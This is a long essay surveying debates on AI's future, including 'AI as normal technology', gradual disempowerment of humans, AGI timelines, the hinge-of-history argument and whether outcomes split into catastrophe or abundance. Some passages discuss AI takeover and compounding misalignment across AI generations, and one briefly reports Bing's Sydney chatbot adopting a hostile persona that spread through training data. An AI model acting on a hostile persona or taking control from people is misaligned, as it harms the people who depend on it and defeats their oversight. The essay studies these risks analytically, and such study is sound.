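Critics reply that slow adoption is little guide to where AI will end up. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual impacts don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, explains why the Industrial Revolution may be a poor comparison. People moved to mental work when machines replaced muscle, but it isn't obvious where they would move if machines replaced brains as well. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. Theahura thinks it can, because companies could pay people to record themselves doing any job and then train AI on the recordings. If that's right, AI would also take the jobs supervising AI, though perhaps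 only after several decades.

A more urgent objection is that AI research doesn't have to wait for hospitals and insurers, because the people who build the tools are also the first to use them. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* cites an early 2026 report that Anthropic's model Claude was writing 70% to 90% of the code used to develop the company's future models. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two each leading lab's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. A hospital that spent ten years preparing to adopt today's AI might then find the labs several generations ahead.

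In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement can't remove obstacles that lie outside AI. Even with a better model, people still have to wait for the results of a drug trial, and the model can't repeal a law. This argument is good for predicting how soon AI will transform the economy but weaker for predicting who might gain power, because a group that wants power can adopt AI without waiting for anyone else.

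Kapoor and Narayanan accept something close to this point about misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed with them about jobs but was much more worried about danger. They replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that their argument about misuse never relied on slow diffusion, since an attacker doesn't have to go through organizational adoption. It relies on society's ability to build defenses. A government or company planning to seize power would be in the same position as the attacker.

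The events of 2026 have been kinder to some of their predictions than to others:

- **The economy.** Thompson's review in May found average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. This is what they expected.
- **Software.** In April 2025 they described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, and unreliability as a major barrier to useful AI agents. That soon looked out of date. When Google said in May 2026 that its agents had built an operating system for $916.92, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticized the evidence. The "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines, for instance, and Google hadn't checked whether the agents had copied existing code. But they also accepted that there was mounting evidence of agents working on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting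 stuck.
- **Self-improvement.** They expected automation of AI research to increase gradually, and in September 2025 they wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace fits the first prediction and makes the second look much too confident. Epoch AI's test, in which agents fell far short of a human discovery, is some support for their caution.
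- **Forecasting and persuasion.** They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. This is hard to score, because they left open how much allowance to make for human failings such as impatience.

In their guide, they told readers that a new breakthrough shouldn't count against their thesis, because the thesis concerns what happens after breakthroughs. This is consistent, but it makes the thesis slow to test. An ordinary economy in 2028 would fit both their account and an intelligence explosion that had only just begun. In a footnote, they did say they would more likely be wrong if recursive self-improvement were achieved.

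By July 2026, Narayanan was stating the footnote's caveat prominently. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, he said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one through recursive self-improvement. He still argued that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, and he defended the view again in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). But the condition is a large one, because the guide had presented the thesis as holding even if AI learned to improve itself, on the grounds that many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. In Seoul he allowed that self-improvement might make AI's future effects look very different from its past ones.

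### How people could become unnecessary

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) accept that change may be gradual but doubt that this makes it safe. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. The researchers think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

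In the economy, firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. Wages and other pay have made up about 60% of American output for over a century. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. Employers also don't have to pay an AI a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it. Young people have less reason to train for jobs they expect to disappear, which speeds up the change. In the milder version of this outcome, people stay rich through investments or state payments but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities.

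In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. The healthy job figures of 2026 are therefore consistent with both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI as Normal Technology*.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the damage it could do. This limit would disappear if AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed most of what circulates. A small early example came in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an erratic and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of text were later enough to make another company's model behave the same way. Many people will also welcome AI into their lives because it can be more patient than most friends.

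The state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and this has given rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future state to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments have less reason to listen to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies, and used AI to run its offices and police its streets, would need its citizens even less. It might still hold elections, but ignoring the results would be less risky.

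The paper argues that using one of these institutions to repair another often just moves the problem. Suppose AI takes most of the jobs and the government pays everyone a basic income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on a state that doesn't depend on them. If officials protect the public from AI propaganda, they gain the power to decide what people may read. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

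People could gradually lose influence even if nobody intends harm and no AI has plans of its own. A company automates to stay in business, a ministry buys software to shorten queues, and a lonely person turns to an AI companion. Every AI system involved may be doing what its user asked. Over time, people could lose so much influence that they couldn't secure the resources they need to live, which is why "Gradual Disempowerment" treats this as a route to existential catastrophe. The paper suggests some countermeasures but says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

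The weakest step in the argument is from a state that doesn't need its people to a state that neglects them. Norway has had enormous oil revenues for decades and is still a healthy democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its voters and courts held the government accountable. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, hospitals and army. Even a state funded by oil needs people to run it, so no existing country is a full test of their argument.

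Whether the timing claim holds depends largely on how long the process takes. The process ends in something like lock-in, so there would be a last year in which people could still reverse it, although they might not recognize that year at the time. If the process took ten years from the arrival of AGI, the timing claim would be roughly true even without a decisive moment. If it took a hundred, several generations would have a chance to change course.

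### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences doubts that the decline would be so smooth. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it. In its scenario, people lose their livelihoods and influence without organizing much opposition. He thinks this is unlikely, given how people have reacted to new machines before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the weavers were.

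Jedlička describes several ways resistance could build up. People act on what they believe a technology is doing to them, whether or not they are right, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it will fail. Those who feel that AI restricts their freedom may push back to regain it. Over time, society could divide into "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI companies, and radicals who want to shut the companies down. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party controls AI more tightly. This makes a uniform global decline less likely, though competition between states might eventually push them in the same direction.

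His term "social singularity" refers to the point at which people's expectations about superintelligence become strong enough to change the course of AI. This could happen before superintelligence exists. Predictions of superintelligence might even alarm enough people that they prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues considered revolt, but Jedlička's main complaint is that they dismissed it too quickly. They argue that a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down early, and that automated security forces wouldn't refuse orders. If they are right, the outcome depends on whether people rebel before or after the state stops needing human soldiers. Jedlička concedes that the decline might last a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it. But the longer it lasts, the more of the police and army the state may have automated. His own examples aren't very encouraging either,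 since he acknowledges that the direct effects of the Luddite and Swing revolts were often short-lived.

He also admits that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power and fix a society's path permanently. Such an uprising would be a decisive moment, so his critique only partly counts against the timing claim. It counts more clearly against the few-people claim, because strikers, rioters and the soldiers sent to stop them would all help determine the outcome.

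### When do people expect AGI?

The time available to adapt or revolt depends partly on how soon AGI arrives. Forecasts differ by more than a decade, partly because they use different definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defined parity as performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, which requires far less than doing a physicist's job.

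In November 2026, AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated a far more demanding milestone, an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil, the more skeptical of the two, put the chance at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, who had earlier moved his forecast for superintelligence to 2034, now expects it in 2027. They agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge and that society needs a serious plan either way. It would be odd to ignore even a 20% chance of this happening within about two years.

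### An old argument about technology

Reading all of these forecasts and knowing exactly how a language model works may not be enough to tell someone whether to prepare for 2027 or 2040. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) think this is because the dispute is largely about the history of technology, on which computer scientists have no special authority. They divide people in the dispute into transformationalists, who believe that AGI is coming and will remake society, and skeptics, who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider this inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technological progress follows over the long run.

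People were arguing about the last question well before computers existed. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed how quickly coal extraction kept doubling and derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known strong transformationalist, makes a more careful argument. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that the next one takes over and climbs more steeply, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating.

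These views of history affect how people interpret the same evidence. Someone who thinks of AI as the new electricity would take METR's finding about Anthropic to mean that programmers have acquired an excellent tool, while a follower of Kurzweil would see the curve getting steeper, as expected. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict beyond a certain horizon, which is an answer to Fisher and Severini's question about time frames. Jedlička's disagreement with *Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about how societies respond when a technology threatens them, rather than about computers.

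Some of the dispute has become more technical since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025. The labs can now measure whether each improvement in AI makes the next one harder to find, even if they don't publish the answer. Historians are still needed as much as engineers to work out how long armies, courts and hospitals take to change.

Beliefs about technology can also change what happens. Fisher and Severini point out that believing a transformation is coming creates pressure to achieve it first. An executive who thinks AGI is inevitable has a reason to build it before anyone else does, and the attempt makes AGI more likely.

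## Is ours the most influential time in history?

If civilization could last for millions of years, the claim that AGI will settle its future by 2035 implies that nearly everything depends on a decade we happen to be alive for. Several philosophers have asked whether that is too great a coincidence to believe. Most of their arguments don't depend on how AI works.

### Where the idea came from

Derek Parfit, an Oxford moral philosopher, wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011), he called this period the hinge of history and added that people who survived it could spread through the galaxy. In a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015, he said it might be "the most critical part of the history of the universe". If there is no other intelligent life and we die out, nobody will build the civilization that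 could have lasted for billions of years.

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that on many planets a species learns to do science, which soon gives it the power to destroy itself. Some species limit what their members may do and survive this "time of perils", while the rest die. For humans, the time of perils began with nuclear weapons.

Nick Bostrom presented AI as the main danger. In *Superintelligence* he wrote that controlling a superintelligent system is probably "the last challenge we will ever face", whether we succeed or fail. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six and attributed almost two thirds of that risk to misaligned superintelligence.

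MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, found that Parfit gave only one argument for his claim, in the 2015 talk. Parfit argued that one asteroid could wipe out a species living on a single planet, so the danger should fall once people have settled other planets. MacAskill then separated two views that could support the claim. On the time-of-perils view, people might go extinct soon, but if they don't, they will probably be safe for a very long time. On the value lock-in view, somebody will soon have technology that can keep their values in force indefinitely.

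The time-of-perils view requires that the present is dangerous and that the danger won't be greater later. If it will be greater in 2500, then 2500 may be the more important date. People must also be able to reduce the danger, or the view has no practical use. Finally, the danger must eventually fall, because otherwise there is no long future to protect.

David Thorstad worked out the consequences of that last possibility in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, r. People who survive this century can expect 1/r centuries in total, counting this one. Eliminating this century's risk raises the chance of survival by r, so the gain is r × 1/r, or one century, whether r is 1% or 50%. But if the risk falls to a lower level p after this century, the gain is r/p. With a risk of one in six now and one in 10,000 per century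 afterwards, the gain is nearly 1,700 centuries.

The enormous value of preventing extinction therefore depends almost entirely on risk falling later, and Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting that. Richer societies might buy more safety, but growth also produces new dangers. People might become wiser, but there is little sign that they will do so quickly. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but MacAskill points out that it would give little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

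People who accept the bifurcation thesis could reply that AGI will reduce the risk by protecting people from every other danger. But this reply depends on lock-in, because the risk would rise again if a later government could switch the protection off. The timescale is also a problem for the time-of-perils view, because Parfit's dangerous period lasts centuries and the thesis is about a few years. Extinction in 2030 would fix the long-run future without any lock-in, but survival wouldn't fix much by itself, so the thesis needs the lock-in view for its claim about abundance.

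### Influential or only pivotal?

MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. He chose this definition to help altruists decide whether to give their money away now or invest it to give later.

Investing money to give later looks very attractive to longtermists, who care mainly about how the distant future goes. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the world economy grows one percentage point more slowly than that, the donor's share of it also grows sevenfold. And if civilization might last a billion years, a delay of two centuries does almost no harm. A longtermist donor should therefore pass the money on to younger people with the same values, unless the present offers opportunities that later generations won't have.

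The definition depends on what people know because it uses expected good. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of humanity but had no way of knowing this. That person lived at a pivotal time but was not influential. The definition also measures what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics but did not try, would count as highly influential despite having changed nothing.

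The next ten years could be pivotal in this sense without being influential. AGI might permanently set the course of the future while nobody can tell which laws or research projects would improve the result. The timing claim would then be true, but a donor might still do better to wait. So an argument that we are not especially influential doesn't necessarily count against the timing claim.

### Three royal flushes in a row

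MacAskill examines the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, in a civilization that goes on to settle the stars. He suggests making "among the most influential" less vague by reading it as "in the top million".

His first argument concerns base rates. It uses Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, the principle that, before looking at any evidence, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the people you might have been. If m out of n people have some property, your prior probability of having it is m/n. A resident of Scotland, for example, has a prior probability of 100 in 5.4 million of being one of its 100 funniest people.

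If people settle just 0.1% of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, and each has a population like the Earth's, a trillion trillion people are still to come. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is 10⁶/10²⁴, or 1 in 10¹⁸, which is roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the prior is 1 in 10⁸, which is closer to the chance of winning the lottery.

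The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the updated odds. Raising a probability from 1 in 10⁸ to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. A clinical trial that barely meets the usual standard of statistical significance gives a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. MacAskill couldn't see how informal arguments about superintelligence could be millions of times stronger evidence than a good trial.

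But people rightly believe very improbable things all the time. If you shuffle a deck of cards and deal it face up, the order you see had about a 1 in 10⁶⁸ chance of occurring, yet you should believe it. MacAskill answers that some improbable claims are also fishy, meaning that there is a more likely explanation for why they seem true. If the cards come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs to the ace of spades, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Likewise, if you conclude that you are one of the most influential people who will ever live, you should suspect your reasoning. Current events look larger than distant ones, and people who want action on extinction risk have a motive to think the risk is high.

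His example is Li Si, a philosopher and adviser in the state of Qin, who urged his king to conquer the rival Chinese states immediately because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The king conquered them and became the First Emperor. His dynasty soon collapsed, but the idea of a united China has lasted for more than two thousand years. So Li Si was right that the moment was important, but he had no good reason to rank it above every other.

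MacAskill first published the argument in a 2019 blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* The post lists other periods when people could easily have thought the same of their own time, including the early years of Christianity, the Reformation and both world wars. If even one century in a hundred would mistakenly give its inhabitants that impression, then having it provides a Bayes factor of at most 100. MacAskill put his own probability that this is the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, and said that the numbers felt made up.

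### Would later people know better?

MacAskill's second argument is inductive. He considers a well-educated European in 1600 who could either spend money on improving the long-run future or pass it on to us, and argues that we would prefer to have the money. That person probably believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival and could have done nothing about them. They probably also thought slavery was natural and torturing heretics was right.

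The same is true, less obviously, of someone in 1970. Scientists hadn't yet described nuclear winter, and philosophers had hardly begun to study how to value the lives of people who don't yet exist. People have become more influential mainly because they have learned more about the world and about ethics. They will probably keep learning, so later generations should be more influential still. MacAskill still thinks people should act eventually, because progress in understanding will slow and there will then be less to gain from waiting.

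People who expect lock-in can reply that knowledge makes people influential only while they still have choices. If a few governments fix the future permanently in 2035, the people of 2100 may understand ethics much better than we do but be unable to change anything. The inductive argument also gives little evidence about whether a time is pivotal, because it mostly concerns how well people understand their choices.

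MacAskill himself sees good reasons to think the present is unusual. Everyone still lives on one planet, so a single person can reach or endanger all of civilization. Economic growth is also much too fast to last. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years there would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth brings dangerous inventions sooner, and he considers this the strongest argument against his view. But it suggests only that the most influential people may live within the next few thousand years, not that they are alive now.

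### Mogensen's reply

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) argues that the base-rate argument addresses a different claim from the one Parfit made. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that civilization survives and spreads across the stars, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that our survival is in doubt and we should do something about it.

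Mogensen's remedy is to assume only that the expected number of future people is astronomical. This allows for a serious chance of extinction soon. It also changes the calculation, which he sets out as follows:

1. Let N be the number of people from now on, in millions. If N is known, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1/N.
2. N isn't known, so we have to average 1/N over its possible values, weighting each by its probability. The result is E(1/N), the expected value of 1/N.
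3. It is tempting to average N first and then take 1/E(N). That gives a different and usually much smaller number.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive when he wrote are the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion more will follow. In millions, N is then either 7,700 or about 10¹⁸. The average of N is about 9 × 10¹⁷, so 1/E(N) is roughly 1 in 10¹⁸. But E(1/N) is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher. Nearly all of E(1/N) comes from the possibility that the future is short.

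A prior of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ is still only 1 in 77,000. It is small largely because the question concerns a million individuals out of the billions now alive. If we ask about whole generations instead, a 10% chance that no generation follows ours is also a 10% chance that no later generation will be more influential.

MacAskill can rescue part of his argument. In an edit to his 2019 post, he noted that people who believe we live at the hinge of history usually think that wise action now would lead to an enormous future. They must therefore give a significant probability to the combination of an enormous future and our being the people who secured it. Even with Mogensen's correction, the self-sampling assumption makes our special position extremely unlikely if the future is enormous.

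Mogensen also criticizes the inductive argument because it implies that we are more influential than everyone before us, which is itself improbable under the self-sampling assumption. His larger complaint is that MacAskill never clearly distinguishes spending from investing. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investing but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. It isn't clear why persuading people to oppose torture should count differently from persuading them to be altruists. The natural definition of an investment is something that brings benefits in the distant future, but then everything a longtermist does would be an investment, and there would be no choice to make between spending and investing.

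The most damaging objection is that MacAskill's history shows only that spending has become much more effective, while a donor today has to know whether spending does more good than investing. Suppose the two have always done equal good, and both do ten times as much now as in 1600. Spending has then become ten times as effective, but the donor has no reason to prefer waiting.

### The coincidence of being early

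Ord replied to MacAskill's original post by rejecting its prior, the self-sampling assumption, which treats every person as equally likely to be the most influential, however late they live. Ord thinks this prior is wrong for events that can happen only once, such as extinction or lock-in. If each century has the same chance of bringing such an event, provided it hasn't happened already, then an earlier century is more likely to be the decisive one than a later century.

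He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. After n periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002 for this century. Ord prefers to count lives instead of years. About one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%.

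MacAskill objected that the same rule would have given the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live. The rule's answer also depends heavily on when the counting starts. Ord replied that he would use the rule only where an early event can prevent a later one, or where nobody knows how many people there will be. He conceded that the rule would have predicted a decisive event long before now. His precise figure is therefore hard to defend, but he needs only the weaker claim that the prior should decline over time. If it does, MacAskill can't treat the astronomically small number as a neutral starting point.

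Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, found a simpler weakness. Suppose that a trillion trillion people will live. About a hundred billion have been born so far, so a randomly chosen person has a 1 in 10¹³ chance of being among them. If the future is that large, something that unlikely has already happened to each of us. About 5–10% of those early people are alive today. If early generations are the influential ones, being in the most influential generation is therefore only 10 to 20 times less likely than being early.

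There are good reasons to think that people who live early in history have unusual influence over the future. If a small population on one planet dies out, there will be no later generations, whereas people in distant star systems may not even be able to reach one another. Shlegeris concludes that if the coincidence of living so early bothers us, we should doubt that the future will be enormous, or suspect that we are living in a simulation of an early period. This is the best answer to the base-rate argument because it also works against MacAskill's revised version. It explains our influence by how early we live, which everyone who expects an enormous future already has to accept.

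Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a similar point in his blog series *The Most Important Century* (2021). He argued that even if people take 100,000 years to settle the galaxy, we live in a tiny fraction of its history, just before an enormous change. He thought this century could be the most important ever because AI might automate scientific research, and he estimated a chance of about two thirds that AI that transformative would arrive by 2100. But his claim is about the whole century, so it could be true even if the important decisions come in 2085 rather than in the next few years.

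The comparison with people a million years from now hardly matters to a donor, because nobody can reliably send them money. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* considers only the next thousand years. If the best time to spend is a 20-year period in that span, the prior probability that we are in it is 1 in 50. MacAskill accepts that a restricted claim like this is much more plausible, though he thinks the coming centuries may be as influential as the present.

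These priors are for slightly different claims, but they show how much depends on the choice:

| Starting point | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, a trillion trillion people to come | 1 in 10¹⁸ | about 10¹⁷ |
| MacAskill, a hundred trillion people to come | 1 in 10⁸ | about 11 million |
| Mogensen, 10% chance that ours is the last generation | 1 in 77,000 | about 8,600 |
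| One 20-year period in the next thousand years | 1 in 50 | about 5 |
| Ord, counting lives | 1 in 20 | about 2 |

The facts about AI are the same in every row. A person who starts from either of the last two rows needs only ordinary evidence to take the possibility seriously.

### MacAskill changes his mind

By 2025 MacAskill was working full time on preparing for AGI. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked him about his earlier skepticism. MacAskill replied that he had been comparing two ways of thinking, the outside view and the inside view. People who take the outside view expect long-run trends to continue and our time to be nothing special, while those who take the inside view look at the mechanisms behind a particular development. He had concluded that people taking the inside view were making better predictions. In early 2020, for instance, people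 who took the exponential growth of the coronavirus seriously foresaw the pandemic, while those who expected life to continue as usual did not. He thought inside-view reasoners had also been right about solar power and the progress of AI.

The fishiness argument was that we are more likely to be reasoning badly than to be at the hinge of history, so a good track record makes bad reasoning a less likely explanation. But MacAskill assessed the track record informally, and said he wished he had done it properly. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, don't share many of his new views. And predicting the spread of a virus over two months is a poor test of whether someone can predict who will hold power in a thousand years.

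He also thought the evidence about AI had improved a lot. In 2020 he complained that the arguments for a hinge mostly didn't use data or extrapolate trends. In the interview, he could point to well-documented trends in computing power and algorithms, and to models that were doing well on tests of machine learning research. METR's findings at Anthropic have since added to this evidence. But all of it concerns the speed of AI progress. The evidence on whether lock-in would follow is still mostly informal argument.

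A third reason was that investment in AI is growing extremely fast from a small base. AI can go from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once, so he expected unusually rapid progress during that shift. He called the next five or ten years "a special time". This suggests a probability far above 0.1%, but he didn't say that they would be the most influential years ever.

MacAskill's advice to donors has changed less than one might expect. In Forethought's podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion instead of before it. A donor who invests with transformative AI in mind might see returns of 10 to 100 times. By then the money could also pay for AI researchers, so charities would no longer struggle to find enough good staff.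 MacAskill still thinks the most influential time to spend is in the future, but he now puts it perhaps a few years away instead of a few centuries.

The case for waiting also has problems. Many other donors may own shares in AI companies, and if their money also grows a hundredfold, no single donor's share of the total increases. Money saved for later also can't prevent a catastrophe that happens before it is spent. MacAskill worries that charities may have to learn from experience how to spend well, which extra AI workers couldn't speed up. According to the podcast, the case for waiting is also much weaker for small donors.

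In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026), he discussed how to use money both during and after the intelligence explosion. If money can still do a lot of good after superintelligence arrives, its arrival hasn't settled everything. This fits his view that there is much more to a good future than avoiding an AI takeover.

Ord has moved less. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said that an intelligence explosion was unlikely but credible, and gave 2038 as his median date for AI that would be able to take over the world and would at least double the pace of science. He couldn't rule out that it would arrive within nine months. But if his median is right, several American presidents will have left office by then, and the people now running the AI companies may have retired.

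### Hinges without forks

Even if this is the most influential time in history, it may have more than two possible outcomes. MacAskill's 2019 post lists the writing of the US Constitution among past candidates for the most influential time. John Adams expected the new American institutions to last for thousands of years, and thought that if they began badly, only an accident would put them right. Yet the delegates in Philadelphia could have written hundreds of different constitutions, some a little better than the real one and some much worse.

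A period can also be a hinge of history without a small number of people making the decisions. Another of MacAskill's candidates is the Axial Age, the period in the first millennium BC when several major religious traditions took shape. Prophets and kings influenced which of them spread, but so did merchants, soldiers and millions of ordinary converts. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis imagined one age gaining mastery over all later ones, and he thought "a minority smaller still" would hold the power within it. That is a plausible prediction about who would control technology powerful enough to do this, but it needs a separate argument, because a generation could also bind its descendants by referendum.

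A decision can be enormously important without coming at the most influential time. How the present ranks against other times matters to donors because they can save a dollar in 2027 and spend it in 2060. But a government that must decide in 2028 whether to let a company build a dangerous system can't save the decision for wiser people. Those people may later face a bigger decision, such as how to divide up the stars, but they will never exist if the government chooses badly and everyone dies.

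## Does the future really divide into catastrophe and abundance?

People who say AGI will end in either catastrophe or abundance are claiming that hardly any futures lie in between. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this claim Dichotomy in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Dichotomy implies that if we scored every possible future by how good it is and plotted how likely each score is, the graph would have a peak near zero, another at some very high value, and almost nothing between them. It also implies that no action could move the future into the gap.

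MacAskill and Assadi think this is false, and they argue against a rule of thumb that depends on it. Under Nick Bostrom's Maxipok rule, people who want to do good should maximize the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. That is all anyone can do for the distant future if there are only two outcomes, but the rule can go wrong if there are more. Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future permanently 5% worse. Someone following Maxipok would choose the government, even though the future would be worth 95% of its full value with it and, on average, 99% without it.

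### What would produce two peaks?

Someone can be very unsure how AGI will turn out and still think a mixed result is more likely than either catastrophe or abundance. Suppose the world after AGI faces ten problems, such as disease, war and the distribution of wealth, and people have even odds of solving each one. If the problems are independent, there is a 66% chance that people solve four to six of them, and only a 2% chance that they solve at most one or at least nine.

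Now suppose that a single coin flip decides all ten problems, because one superintelligence either solves or ruins everything. The odds for each problem are the same as before, but every future now scores 0 or 100. Two peaks therefore require either something that makes the problems go well or badly together, or a process that pushes middling futures towards one extreme or the other.

Superintelligence might lead to either abundance or catastrophe. If it did what people wanted, it could cure diseases, make energy cheap, help hostile governments reach agreements and spot the next dangerous technology early. People could keep using it on whatever problems remained. If it took over and had no use for people, nobody would be left to repair the damage.

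A July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes one way small differences could grow. It treats AI systems helping to build their successors as a continuous process in which misalignment rises or falls over time. The author doubts that the rate of change will be exactly zero, so misalignment should either grow or shrink. If each generation of AI were 10% more misaligned than the last, the fiftieth would be about 107 times as misaligned as the first. If each were 10% less misaligned, the fiftieth would have only about 0.6% of the first generation's misalignment.

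But misalignment could stay at a middling level without any such coincidence. Developers might tighten their checks after a bad incident and relax them when things went well, which would keep misalignment roughly steady. This is plausible while people control the process, but less so once AI systems improve one another faster than anyone can check. Solving misalignment also wouldn't guarantee abundance for everyone, because perfectly obedient AI would obey a dictator too.

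Bostrom gave another reason to expect an upper peak. He suggested that many civilizations, once they were good enough, would keep improving until they were close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in anything that comes close enough. Their counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to hear the arguments. Bostrom's suggestion is most plausible for problems that almost everyone wants to solve, such as cancer, and much less plausible where somebody powerful benefits from the problem.

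### Sharing out the stars

Different groups might also divide the world's resources, or eventually the galaxy's. MacAskill and Assadi use the name "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value from a given amount of matter and energy. Suppose valorium is thousands of times better than anything else made from the same resources. If a tenth of the stars go to people who make it, the future has about a tenth of its possible value. The share could just as easily be three tenths or eight tenths.

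They add that even someone who finds Dichotomy fairly convincing should not expect two clean peaks. If you give even odds to a theory with two peaks and one that makes every score from 0 to 100 equally likely, the chance of a score between 20 and 80 should be 30%. They admit that this calculation is too simple. If the best futures were a thousand times better on the two-peaked theory, every future the other theory predicts would score close to zero on a common scale, and the gap between the peaks would reappear. But they see no good reason to think the stakes would be that much higher just because good societies converge, or because value has a ceiling.

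Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, made two good replies. One commenter pointed out that if a vast number of groups share the resources, their differences will average out. Futures in which people survive would then all be worth about the same, and avoiding extinction before the division would matter most. This does produce two peaks, but the upper one is at the average, which might be far short of abundance.

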